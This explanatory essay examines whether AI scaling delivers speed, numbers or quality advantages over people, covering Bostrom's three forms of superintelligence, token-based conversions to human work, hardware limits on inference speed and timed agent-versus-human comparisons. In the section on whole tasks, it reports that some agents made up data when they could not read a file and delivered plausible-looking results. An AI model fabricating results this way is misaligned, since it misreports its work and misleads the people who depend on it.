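# Speed, numbers or quality: which superhuman advantage AI scaling is delivering

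## Three ways to outdo people, and how to measure them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems could outdo people at intellectual work in three ways. A system could do what a person does in less time. It could run as many copies at once and get more work done than any human group. Or it could think better than the best people and reach results that those people would not reach with any amount of time or help. AI companies improve their systems largely by scaling, which means training models with more computing power and data, and buying more chips to run them. Scaling can increase all three advantages, but not necessarily at the same rate, so a forecast of the next few years depends a good deal on which advantage the forecaster has in mind.

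The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), he suggested that the limited supply of human brain power may limit the pace of civilisation more than anything else. If he is right, anything that adds to the supply of thinking matters a great deal. He describes the forms this could take in the third chapter of his 2014 book of the same title.

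### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every field of interest. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), a paper on deliberately limiting AI systems, quotes his definition of each of its three forms.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". The simplest case is a whole brain emulation (software that reproduces the workings of a human brain) on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's example of an emulation that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological brain, reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without a break, and the thesis need not be beyond the ability of an ordinary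 doctoral student.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with so many people that 700,000 Newtons or Einsteins would be alive at once, assuming one for every 10 billion people. Weaker versions are common. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* mentions a hospital, which treats more kinds of illness than any one member of its staff could, and the simpler case of ten therapists, who see ten times as many patients as one.

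A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Any example has to be an analogy, since nobody can exhibit a thought that people are unable to have. Bostrom points to the gap between people and other animals, and to the gap between people with and without a particular mental capacity. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, explains that on his account such a system can do intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, but need not be better or faster at the tasks they can. Adding more people may not close this kind of gap. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

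Bostrom also says the three forms differ in "direct reach", because each suits different tasks, but have the same "indirect reach", because any one of them could eventually build the other two.

*Superintelligence 5* lists three reasons why speed and numbers are not interchangeable, though both yield more thinking per day. Numbers help only when someone can break the task into parts for workers to do at the same time; communicating takes up some of the workers' effort; and a group cannot produce a single item as quickly as one comparably fast mind. A fast mind therefore seems able to do anything a group can, at least as well. One exception is work that benefits from people with different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could perhaps try different approaches in turn.

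### Advantages that fall short of superintelligence

These definitions are very demanding, and an advantage can matter without meeting any of their conditions. The speedup has to be large, the collective has to outclass every existing organisation as well as every individual, and the superiority has to hold across many fields.

Corporations are a familiar example of outdoing individuals. As AISafety.info observes, a company can design a whole smartphone or run thousands of coffee shops at once, which no individual could do. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, or play great chess at a second per move. A pocket calculator is limited in a different way, because arithmetic is the only thing it does better than everyone. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses "savant" for a computing system that greatly exceeds people in one or a few domains,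 and includes protein-folding predictors as examples.

Partial cases need more modest terms. A speed advantage means doing what a person can do, but in less elapsed time. A collective advantage means achieving more than human groups can, by running many copies that work together. A quality advantage means doing intellectual work that the best people cannot do in practice, even with more time or more colleagues. Each advantage comes in degrees, and a system can have one on some tasks but not others.

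### One model, many copies

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models. A language model is essentially a long list of learned numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. During training, developers run the model on enormous amounts of text and gradually adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. In later rounds, they reward it for solving problems correctly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

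Inference compute is the arithmetic needed to run a model after training. To write, the model computes a prediction, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again, so each token depends on those before it. Many models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for any given token. Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time, had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. This implies about 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

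In principle, a person could do this arithmetic by hand, and Bostrom grants in a note that people can solve any problem a computer can, given enough time. But at one operation a second, without sleep, computing a single GPT-5 token would take a person between 3,000 and 19,000 years. The definition of a quality advantage therefore needs the words "in practice", because nothing would count as one without them.

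Training happens once per model, apart from later updates. The company can then load the same parameters onto as many chips as it has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on what could follow human-level AI, lists lossless replication of an AI system's code and memory state among the advantages of machines over people. A copy is one running instance of the model, with its own task and its own context. The context is the text available to the copy while it works, including instructions, documents and whatever it has written so far. It is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves it. Copies of a model therefore share everything from training, but they share their later work only if they or their users pass it on.

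Much of what a current model writes never reaches the user because it consists of reasoning tokens, which the model produces to work through a problem before it answers. These tokens use inference compute and take time, and their number varies with the problem, which complicates any comparison with people.

According to *From AGI to ASI*, more computing power can make a system think faster by speeding up sequential steps or by running more steps in parallel. These correspond roughly to serial speed, the number of tokens per second that one copy produces, and throughput, the number that a chip or fleet of chips produces across all its copies. A speed advantage depends on serial speed, while the number of copies that a company can keep busy depends on throughput. A company can raise its throughput by buying more of the same chips without making any copy faster.

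### Converting tokens into human work

Neither measure can be meaningfully compared with a human worker without assuming how many tokens correspond to one worker. Epoch AI used two such conversions in an October 2025 article.

For the thinking-speed yardstick, Epoch AI assumed that people think at around 380 words a minute. Speaking or writing speed is easier to observe but would have understated people's work, because they think far more than they say or write. At three quarters of a word per token, the assumed rate is about 507 tokens a minute, a little over 8 a second, or roughly 240,000 in an eight-hour day.

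One yardstick is the number of tokens an AI needs to do work that takes a person a known amount of time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has a set of mostly software-related tasks and knows how long each takes a skilled person. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for such tasks per hour of human work, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour working day.

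| Yardstick | Tokens per hour of human work | Tokens per eight-hour day | Serial speed at which one copy keeps pace with one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | about 30,000 | about 240,000 | about 8 tokens a second |
| Task cost, low end | 100,000 | 800,000 | about 28 tokens a second |
| Task cost, high end | 1,000,000 | 8,000,000 | about 280 tokens a second |

The two measures differ by a factor of about 3 at the low end (800,000 divided by 240,000) and about 33 at the high end. The last column is calculated from the first by division and excludes any time a copy spends waiting for programs to run.

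A gap this wide between the measures can reverse a conclusion. Measured against the speed of human thought, a hypothetical AI copy that writes 80 tokens a second is ten times as fast as a person. Measured by the tokens it needs to finish a task, it is somewhere between three times as fast and less than a third as fast. Similarly, a fleet that produces 24 million tokens a day does the work of 100 people by the first measure and of between 3 and 30 by the second.

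The task-cost yardstick seems better for most purposes, because it compares the amounts of text needed to do the same task. The thinking-speed yardstick assumes that a token of GPT-5's output is worth as much as a token of human thought, which was plainly false on METR's tasks. But the task-cost figures come from one model and one kind of work. Epoch AI notes that the opposite holds in translation, where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest. Because the ratio of GPT-5 tokens to human tokens varies so much between tasks, Epoch AI combined the two yardsticks instead of choosing one. The figures also date from 2025, and a later model that reasons at shorter or greater length will have a different task cost.

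Estimates of human thinking speed vary. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario of rapid AI progress, equates fifty times human thinking speed with 500 words a second. This implies that a person thinks at 10 words a second, or 600 a minute, which is over one and a half times Epoch AI's figure. This disagreement is small compared with the one between thinking speed and task cost.

Some earlier estimates ignored tokens and divided the available computing power by that of a human brain, for which Epoch AI cites about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Eight hours of brain activity would then equal about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. GPT-5 would need only about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations to write 240,000 tokens, so the same chips would count as a workforce hundreds of times smaller under the brain comparison than under the thinking-speed yardstick.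 Nobody knows the brain's computing power with any precision, which is a good reason to prefer conversions based on observed output.

Any such conversion produces a number of human-equivalents. One human-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches the work of one full-time person, on tasks that the AI can do. Such measures therefore omit the many tasks that GPT-5 could not complete in 2025, however many tokens it used.

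### Level, growth and conversion into work

Even a perfect exchange rate would let us measure only how large an advantage is now, not how fast it is growing or how much of it turns into finished work. Writers on AI often treat these three questions as one.

Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million human-equivalents in late 2025 describes capacity at one point in time. Luke Emberson and David Roodman measured a rate of change in work published in September 2026 and summarised in *Economic impact of AI*, an index of Epoch AI's research. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, they found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. That rate does not show whether AI was cheaper than a person to begin with, which requires comparing their costs directly. On METR's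 tasks, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 did for $1 to $10 what a software engineer would do for $50 to $100.

How much finished work an advantage produces depends on the task and on whether the advantage is in speed, numbers or quality. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. The difference depends on the job's parallelizability, or how far it can be split among people working at the same time. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell applied the point to research. He argued that automation might supply millions of virtual researchers and progress could still be limited by our ability to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

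Speed also helps less when the work depends on processes that can't be sped up. A participant in the reading group gave the example of a superintelligent drug developer, who would still have to follow patients for years to learn a treatment's effects. An advantage in quality doesn't remove every obstacle either. *From AGI to ASI* points out that an intellect far above the human level would still face physical and computational limits, including a ceiling on how much any intelligent system can learn from a given amount of data.

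The claim that AI systems will be fast and numerous before they are better than the best people is about levels at some future date. Growth rates are evidence about it only when combined with starting points, because an advantage that starts far enough behind can grow fastest and still arrive last. Anyone who predicts large effects from speed and numbers alone also needs to estimate how well speed and numbers convert into those effects, which is much harder to work out from a count of chips or tokens than speed or numbers themselves.

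## What limits the speed of a single model

A copy of a model normally writes one token at a time, so its serial speed depends on how long each token takes to produce. On current hardware, most of that time is spent reading data from memory and passing results between chips, with very little spent on arithmetic.

### How a model produces a token

A language model consists of layers, which the chips work through in order. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) analysed three large models with 61 to 126 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes the result.

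To produce a token, the chips read the first layer's active parameters from memory and multiply them by a list of numbers that represents the latest token. They also read the stored context, which contains intermediate results for every earlier token, so they don't have to recompute them. When several chips share a model, each usually holds a slice of every layer, so they have to exchange and add up their partial results before continuing. The output then goes to the next layer. After the last layer, the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one.

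Reading a prompt is much faster than writing, because all of the prompt's tokens exist from the start. The chips can process thousands of them together in each layer, loading the layer's parameters only once, so the main limit is arithmetic. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations to read a 1,000-token prompt, which would take an Nvidia H100 chip about a tenth of a second at its maximum eight-bit speed. Writing 1,000 tokens would take about 30 seconds at the same chip's memory speed, because each token needs its own pass through all the layers.

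AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, read far more than they write. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on many kinds of chip. With the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier turns, so the chips can reuse stored results. Even so, the 90th-percentile wait for the first token is typically between 0.2 and 5 seconds, depending on the system. Writing 413 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes about 4 seconds, so an agent can spend as long waiting for the first token as writing the rest.

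### The memory limit

Chips can do arithmetic while they read, but they can't finish a token before they have read everything it depends on. This gives a simple lower bound:

time per token ≥ bytes read / memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chips can read from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second. If a model has 100 billion active parameters and each takes up one byte, a single chip needs about 30 milliseconds to read them, which limits it to 33 tokens a second. Eight chips can each read an eighth of the parameters at the same time. They need 3.7 milliseconds and could produce up to 268 tokens a second. (The one-chip case is hypothetical, since an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory.)

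The arithmetic for one token would take a single H100 about 0.1 milliseconds, so its processor would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. A formula in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) implies that the chip could do the arithmetic for about 300 tokens in the time it takes to read the parameters once. Companies normally use this spare capacity to serve many users at once, but they can also use some of it to make a single copy of the model run faster.

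The chips also have to read the stored context. Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes per token of context, according to Erdil. With 100,000 tokens in context, it has to read an extra 36 gigabytes for every token it writes, which would take eight H100s another 1.3 milliseconds. Newer designs store less. DeepSeek-V3 stores only about 60 kilobytes per token, and Quilici and colleagues describe a model, Qwen3.5, in which some layers keep a summary that stays the same size as the context grows.

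### The communication limit

Adding chips shortens the reading time but not the exchanges between chips. Suppose a model has 100 layers, with two exchanges per layer, and each exchange takes 5 microseconds. The layers have to run in order, so the delays add up to 1 millisecond per token. Even if reading took no time, the model could not produce more than 1,000 tokens a second.

| Number of chips | Reading time (ms) | Exchange time (ms) | Tokens a second |
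|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 0 | 33 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 211 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 1.0 | 682 |
| 512 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 945 |

These inputs are illustrative, but the delay is realistic for eight chips. In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) measured 5.11 microseconds per exchange on eight of Nvidia's H200s, a version of the H100 with faster memory. They also count two exchanges per layer. The chips spent 3.15 of those microseconds only confirming to each other that data was ready to read or had arrived. The researchers had each chip fetch the data without waiting for confirmation, then check that it was complete and retry if it was not. Together with two other changes, this cut an exchange to 2.44 microseconds, which would raise the ceiling in the example to about 2,050 tokens a second.

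Their measurements also show how little extra chips can help a small model. Going from one chip to eight cut the time per token for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, from 2.73 to 1.43 milliseconds, making it less than twice as fast. Exchanges between chips took up 30 percent of the time on eight chips, so eliminating them would have made the model only about 2.7 times as fast as on one chip. The rest of the shortfall from an eightfold speedup came from other overheads, such as delays within each chip and incomplete use of the memory bandwidth.

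The table overstates the speed with large numbers of chips, because it assumes the delay stays at 5 microseconds no matter how many are used. In a simple model by Erdil, the delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips, and each layer needs four exchanges, so beyond some point adding chips reduces the speed. For the number of parameters and layers in the example, his equations give a maximum speed of about 235 tokens a second, reached with 18 chips.

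Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, are more optimistic. They assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds in a large one. They estimate that the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could reach 776 tokens a second on 128 chips with current memory. In a more detailed version of Erdil's model, it reaches at most 122 tokens a second, even with speculative decoding, a shortcut explained at the end of this section.

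Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about delays. Erdil uses figures for Nvidia's standard software, which takes 6.8 microseconds just to start an exchange. Davies and colleagues use the fastest links demonstrated on specialised hardware, and their model predicted speeds 1.6 to 2.3 times as high as those in a simulation of an unnamed chip. Their results are therefore better read as a target for engineers than as a description of existing systems. For DeepSeek-V3, they also make an error that lowers their speed estimate, because they count all of the model's parameters for every token, although a single user's token needs only a small share of them.

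Both analyses imply that larger models are slower, but less than proportionally. For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, Erdil derives the rule of thumb that the highest achievable speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. A model four times as large would run at half the speed. Google's PaLM models fit the rule well, with best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Speed also depends on a model's shape. In Erdil's equations, doubling the number of layers doubles the time per token, while doubling the width of every layer increases it by only about 60 percent, even though this quadruples the parameters.

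### Reading faster, or reading less

Groq's chips relax the memory limit by keeping the parameters on the processor itself, in memory that is much faster but takes up far more space per byte. Erdil puts their bandwidth at up to 80 terabytes a second, about 24 times that of an H100, yet in 2024 Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia hardware. Each Groq chip holds about 230 megabytes, so the model in the example would need more than 400 of them, and data would have to travel between them for every token.

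The chip company Cerebras reduces that travel by making a single processor out of a whole silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into many chips. Davies and colleagues modelled a hypothetical processor of this kind, along with other designs that use on-chip memory or faster stacked memory. They estimate that such systems could sustain 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second per user, even with 128,000 tokens of context. But when users need only modest speeds, the on-chip designs produce up to ten times fewer tokens per watt than designs with ordinary memory, because they need many more chips to hold the same model.

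A manufacturer could go further and build the parameters into the chip's circuits. This would eliminate the time spent reading parameters, but the chip would still have to read the stored context, and a model that needs several chips would still have to pass data between them. The chip could run only that model, so this approach makes most sense for a small model that a company expects to use unchanged for years. It makes much less sense for leading models, which companies replace every few months.

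Lower precision reduces the number of bytes to read. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two halves the reading time, at some risk to accuracy, but the exchanges between chips take just as long, so the speed less than doubles. Erdil estimates that halving the precision cuts the time per token by around 20 percent, and that doubling the memory bandwidth cuts it by 20 percent or less. For Llama 3 70B, his model gives 83 tokens a second with 16-bit parameters, 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit, at settings that balance speed against cost.

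Sparse models save much more. The feedforward part of each layer in a sparse model contains many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. At one byte per parameter, it reads 49 gigabytes per token, while a dense model of the same size would read 1.6 terabytes. The chips still need enough memory to hold all the parameters, and sparsity does not reduce the number of layers.

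The saving also shrinks as more tokens go through the model together, since different tokens use different experts. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of the 256 selectable experts in a layer for each token, or about 3 percent. If the choices are independent, 32 tokens together use about 64 percent of the experts, and 128 tokens use 98 percent. A sparse model therefore reads the fewest weights when it serves a single user, which is also the most expensive way to run it.

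### Getting several tokens from one pass

The communication limit applies to passes through the model. If each pass takes at least a millisecond, the model can't complete more than 1,000 passes a second, but it can generate more than 1,000 tokens a second if a pass yields more than one token.

Speculative decoding does this by having a small, fast model guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, just as it would read a prompt, using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. It goes through the guesses in order and accepts each with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the large and small models, respectively, give the token. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and picks a replacement. The rule for picking the replacement corrects exactly for any bias in the guesses, so the text has the same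 probability distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

Suppose that the small model guesses k tokens and that the large model accepts each with the same probability a, independently of the others. Every pass produces at least one token, because the large model supplies either a replacement or, if it accepts all the guesses, the token that follows them. It produces a second token with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

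1 + a + a² + … + a<sup>k</sup> = (1 − a<sup>k+1</sup>)/(1 − a)

which is 3.4 for a = 0.8 and k = 4. Erdil found typical acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 in the Llama family, which give between 2.8 and 4.1 tokens per pass with four guesses. More guesses help less and less, and at a = 0.8 the average can never exceed 5.

The speedup is smaller than the number of tokens per pass because guessing takes time. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested several versions of the method in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. When a 1-billion-parameter model guessed for a 70-billion-parameter one, each guess took about an eighth as long as a pass of the large model. With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 0.8, that would reduce the speedup from 3.4 times to about 2.2 times. When the large model had only 8 billion parameters, each guess took closer to three eighths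 as long as a pass, which would reduce the speedup to about 1.3 times.

The measured speedup falls as the chip handles more requests at once. Liu and colleagues tested a version that attaches the guesser to the large model, running Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems. They measured a speedup of 1.73 times with one request at a time and 1.21 times with 128 at once, because other users' tokens then took up the idle capacity. They found similar speedups on long reasoning tasks. *AgentSpec* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports a much steeper fall. Speculative decoding gave a speedup of over 2.5 times for single requests, but it was slower than ordinary decoding with more than 32 at once.

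Poor implementations can eliminate the speedup even for a single user. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports tests on consumer hardware in which the best speedup was 1.61 times and three plausible set-ups slowed generation. In some of these set-ups, software overhead made a single guess take longer than a whole step of the larger model.

At the other extreme, *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an average speedup of almost 5 times for Llama 3.1 70B. The small model runs on separate chips and prepares guesses for several possible outcomes while the large model is still checking the last batch. This method was about 30 percent faster than the best earlier versions of speculative decoding. Liu and colleagues estimated that an ideal combination of existing guessing methods could reach a speedup of 4.9 times. A gain of two to five times for a single user therefore seems attainable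 with good engineering, though sparse models may gain less. If each token independently uses 3 percent of the experts, checking five tokens together requires reading about 15 percent of them, so the chips save little on reading and benefit mainly from exchanging data less often.

Text-diffusion models start with a block of blanks and fill in several at each pass, instead of writing from left to right. Some versions can also revise earlier choices. A model that completed 256 tokens in 32 passes would average eight tokens per pass, or 8,000 tokens a second at 1,000 passes a second.

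A diffusion model can produce inconsistent text because it chooses each token in a pass independently of the others in that pass. If a sentence could equally well mention New York or Los Angeles, filling both blanks at once might produce "New Angeles". More passes reduce such errors but also reduce the speed. Unlike speculative decoding, diffusion doesn't guarantee text as good as that of a model writing one token at a time, so its speed is only meaningful alongside a measure of quality. Developers also can't apply the method to an existing model without training it to write this way.

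### Physical, engineering and economic limits

The strictly physical limits are still far off. A signal in a cable travels about 20 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a round trip between chips 10 metres apart takes about 100 nanoseconds. A pass with two hundred such exchanges would take 20 microseconds, allowing 50,000 passes a second, fifty times the ceiling in the example. Putting the chips closer together would raise this limit further.

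Most of the present delay comes from engineering limits, including the time chips spend confirming that data is ready and the bandwidth of their memory. Progress has been fairly slow. Erdil estimates that the top speed of Llama 3 70B on Nvidia's chips rose from 105 tokens a second on the V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, a 45 percent increase over two generations. Software has sometimes increased speed as much as a new chip. Taneja and colleagues started with a program that merges all the steps of a pass, and it was 2.2 times as fast as vLLM on Qwen3.5 before they improved the exchanges.

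The order in which layers and tokens are computed depends on the model's design, which people can change. Google's PaLM, for instance, computes the attention and feedforward parts of a layer in parallel, which can halve the number of exchanges. Davies and colleagues conclude that better hardware can take large models past 2,000 tokens a second, but that reaching 10,000 or more will require smaller models, shorter contexts or methods that produce more tokens in parallel.

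Economic limits apply well before any of these. A company that wants the highest possible speed has to leave most of its chips' arithmetic capacity idle or pay for scarce on-chip memory, and either choice means fewer tokens for the same money. Many customers have had little reason to pay for that speed, because people read only about 4 to 7 tokens a second, a figure Taneja and colleagues cite. Speed is more valuable for agents and reasoning models, because nobody reads most of what they write and every millisecond saved on a token shortens the whole task.

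## How fast deployed models work compared with people

At standard prices, the best models of 2026 write about 45 to 70 tokens a second. That is around ten times as fast as the best model of mid-2023, but hardly any faster than the best model at the end of 2023.

### Tokens per second since 2023

Some of the earliest figures come from *GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 API response time measurements*, a 2023 thread on OpenAI's forum in which a developer timed the models and posted the results. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took 196 milliseconds per token, or about 5 tokens a second, and 94 milliseconds in a later test. In November its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, took 18 milliseconds, or about 55 tokens a second. Each figure comes from a single run, though the developer found that repeating the runs made no difference.

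Leading models have stayed near that level. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) gives a standard speed of 68 tokens a second for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model from the AI company Anthropic. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis lists 45 tokens a second at the highest reasoning setting. Its page *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* gives 71 for the same setting, and a third Artificial Analysis reading is 54. Because readings for a single model vary this much, small differences between models mean little.

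Lighter models are much faster. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a compilation of Artificial Analysis' figures from June, lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 tokens a second and Mercury 2, a text-diffusion model, at 1,075. It lists GPT-5 Codex, an older OpenAI model for programming, at 195, well above any reading for Astra.

The best models have not become faster at standard prices since late 2023, even though chips have improved. Some of the improvement may have gone into running larger models, but this is hard to check because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models. Two generations of Nvidia chips also made the same model only 45 percent faster, by Erdil's estimate. And a company can use a better chip to serve more customers instead of serving each one faster.

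Longer reasoning has offset some of the models' speed. GPT-4 Turbo started on its answer straight away. At its highest setting, Astra spends an average of 19.2 minutes writing per task in Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, which at 45 tokens a second is about 52,000 tokens. The next setting down takes about half as long, 9.4 minutes, and scores 55 instead of 57.

### Paying for speed

Companies can run the same models faster, and they have started to charge extra for it. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that offered 2.5 times the speed for six times the price, or $150 per million tokens written instead of $25 (Willison, 2026). The faster speed works out at about 170 tokens a second.

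The price soon fell. A later Anthropic price list has fast mode at $50 per million tokens for Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Fast mode* gives $40 for Opus 5.5. Fast mode still writes at no more than 2.5 times the standard speed, and it doesn't shorten the wait before the first token, which matters for agents that make many short requests. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also promises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists fast mode at twice the standard rate, or $100 per million tokens written.

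Low-latency chips make models much faster. Edwards reported that in February 2026 OpenAI began running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model, at more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras' wafer-sized processors. In August it began running a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Cerebras hardware too. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), Sol writes up to 750 tokens a second there, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. *The Sol Also Rises*, a commentary on the plan, put the fast mode of Opus 4.8 at only about 150.

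Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) claims that the extra speed does not reduce quality. Both companies have an interest in these claims. The 750 figure is a maximum, and only selected customers had access at launch. OpenAI's announcement gave no price. Still, if the figure is right, the highest available speed for a leading model has risen about 14-fold since the end of 2023, while the standard speed has barely changed.

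### From tokens to tasks

A copy has to write 28 to 278 tokens a second to work as fast as a person, according to the task-cost yardstick, which comes from GPT-5's work on METR's tasks. The table applies that yardstick to the services above.

| Service | Tokens a second | Pace if an hour of work takes 100,000 tokens | Pace if it takes 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 1.9 times human | 0.19 times human |
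| GPT-6 Astra, highest setting | 45 to 71 | 1.6 to 2.6 times | 0.16 to 0.26 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | about 170 | 6 times | 0.6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 27 times | 2.7 times |

Only Ultrafast reaches the 10 to 100 times human speed that some forecasts assume for future systems, and only on the tasks that need the fewest tokens. But none of these models is GPT-5, and a model that solves problems in fewer tokens than GPT-5 is faster than its figure in the table.

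How long an agent takes on a task can depend more on how many tokens it writes than on how fast it writes them. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) timed dozens of AI agents on computer tasks, using the same virtual machines for all of them, and found that the fast agents were fast mainly because they wrote less. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 3.5 times as many tokens as Astra and took 141 seconds per task to reach a score that Astra reached in 90. The pattern is similar in programming, at least for Astra, which used the fewest tokens of any agent in Artificial Analysis's coding index (2026).

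Writing fewer tokens doesn't always save time, however. An agent using Gemini 3 Flash Preview on its low reasoning setting wrote about 1,600 tokens per task and took 492 seconds. On the medium setting it wrote about 4,100 tokens but took 268 seconds, because it made fewer mistakes and needed 33 steps instead of 56. Its score also rose from 34 to 58 percent.

Agents also spend a lot of time not writing. In the same tests, Astra on its low setting wrote 1,579 tokens per task and took 89.5 seconds. At 45 to 71 tokens a second, writing would take only 22 to 35 of those seconds. The rest went on things like processing screenshots, starting each reply and waiting for programs to respond.

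### Whole tasks, timed against people

The most direct way to compare speeds is to time people and AI systems on the same work. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, using 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. For each task, they hired three freelancers with relevant experience, who could use any software, including AI. They gave the same tasks to four agent set-ups built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

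The agents took 88.3 to 96.6 percent less time than the people, making them about 9 to 29 times as fast. Much of this difference seems to come from the agents' use of programs, since a short program can replace hundreds of mouse movements. They wrote programs for nearly everything, even visual design, where the people mostly clicked and dragged.

But the agents' work was worse. Some agents made up data when they couldn't read a file and delivered a result that looked plausible. An agent that skips the difficult part hasn't shown a speed advantage. At 60 tokens a second, an agent working 9 times as fast as a person can generate only 24,000 tokens for each hour the work would take a person, a quarter of the low-end figure from METR's tasks. Perhaps these tasks were easier to automate than METR's, or the agents did less of the work.

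An agent's delivery time doesn't include the time somebody then spends checking the work before it is usable. When the freelancers used AI to help with particular steps, they worked about 24 percent more efficiently. When they handed over whole parts of the job, they took 17.7 percent longer, largely because they spent time verifying and debugging. These were 2025 agents, and better ones should need less checking.

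Using a computer through its screen has been much harder for AI to do quickly. The standard test is OSWorld, a set of everyday desktop tasks. People take a median of 112 seconds per task and succeed about 72 percent of the time. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) times two agents on 39 of these tasks and finds that most of the delay comes from calls to the model. It also lists the steps a person would take for each task and compares them with the steps taken by 16 agents. Even the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

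By September 2026 the best agents had caught up with people on this test. In trials by Aggarwal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored 87.6 percent in an average of 86 seconds, and Astra scored 90.8 percent in about 90 seconds. The comparison with people is rough because the agents' times are averages over 50 selected tasks, while the human time is a median over the full test. Most other agents were slower. Kimi K3, a model with published parameters, matched one of Astra's scores but took 4.4 times as long.

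On longer tasks, agents seem to be well ahead of people. The workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and often involve several applications. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Astra, OpenAI's model, took an average of about 15 minutes on 52 of them, with a score of 75 percent. OpenAI itself estimates about 40 minutes per task, based on simulated delays, with a score of 72.6 percent. These figures would make Astra between 2.4 and 6 times as fast as a person, though some of the human times are estimates and Astra still fails on part of the work.

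People are still clearly faster at very short tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on individual parts of an interface. The fastest set-up, using the small model GPT-5.4 mini, took 3.7 times as long as a person, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. The slowest averaged 72 seconds per successful task, so a person would have needed a little over 3 seconds. Larger models might do better, but even Astra on its low setting takes about 2.5 seconds to produce the first token of an answer, according to Artificial Analysis, so two requests would already take longer than the person.

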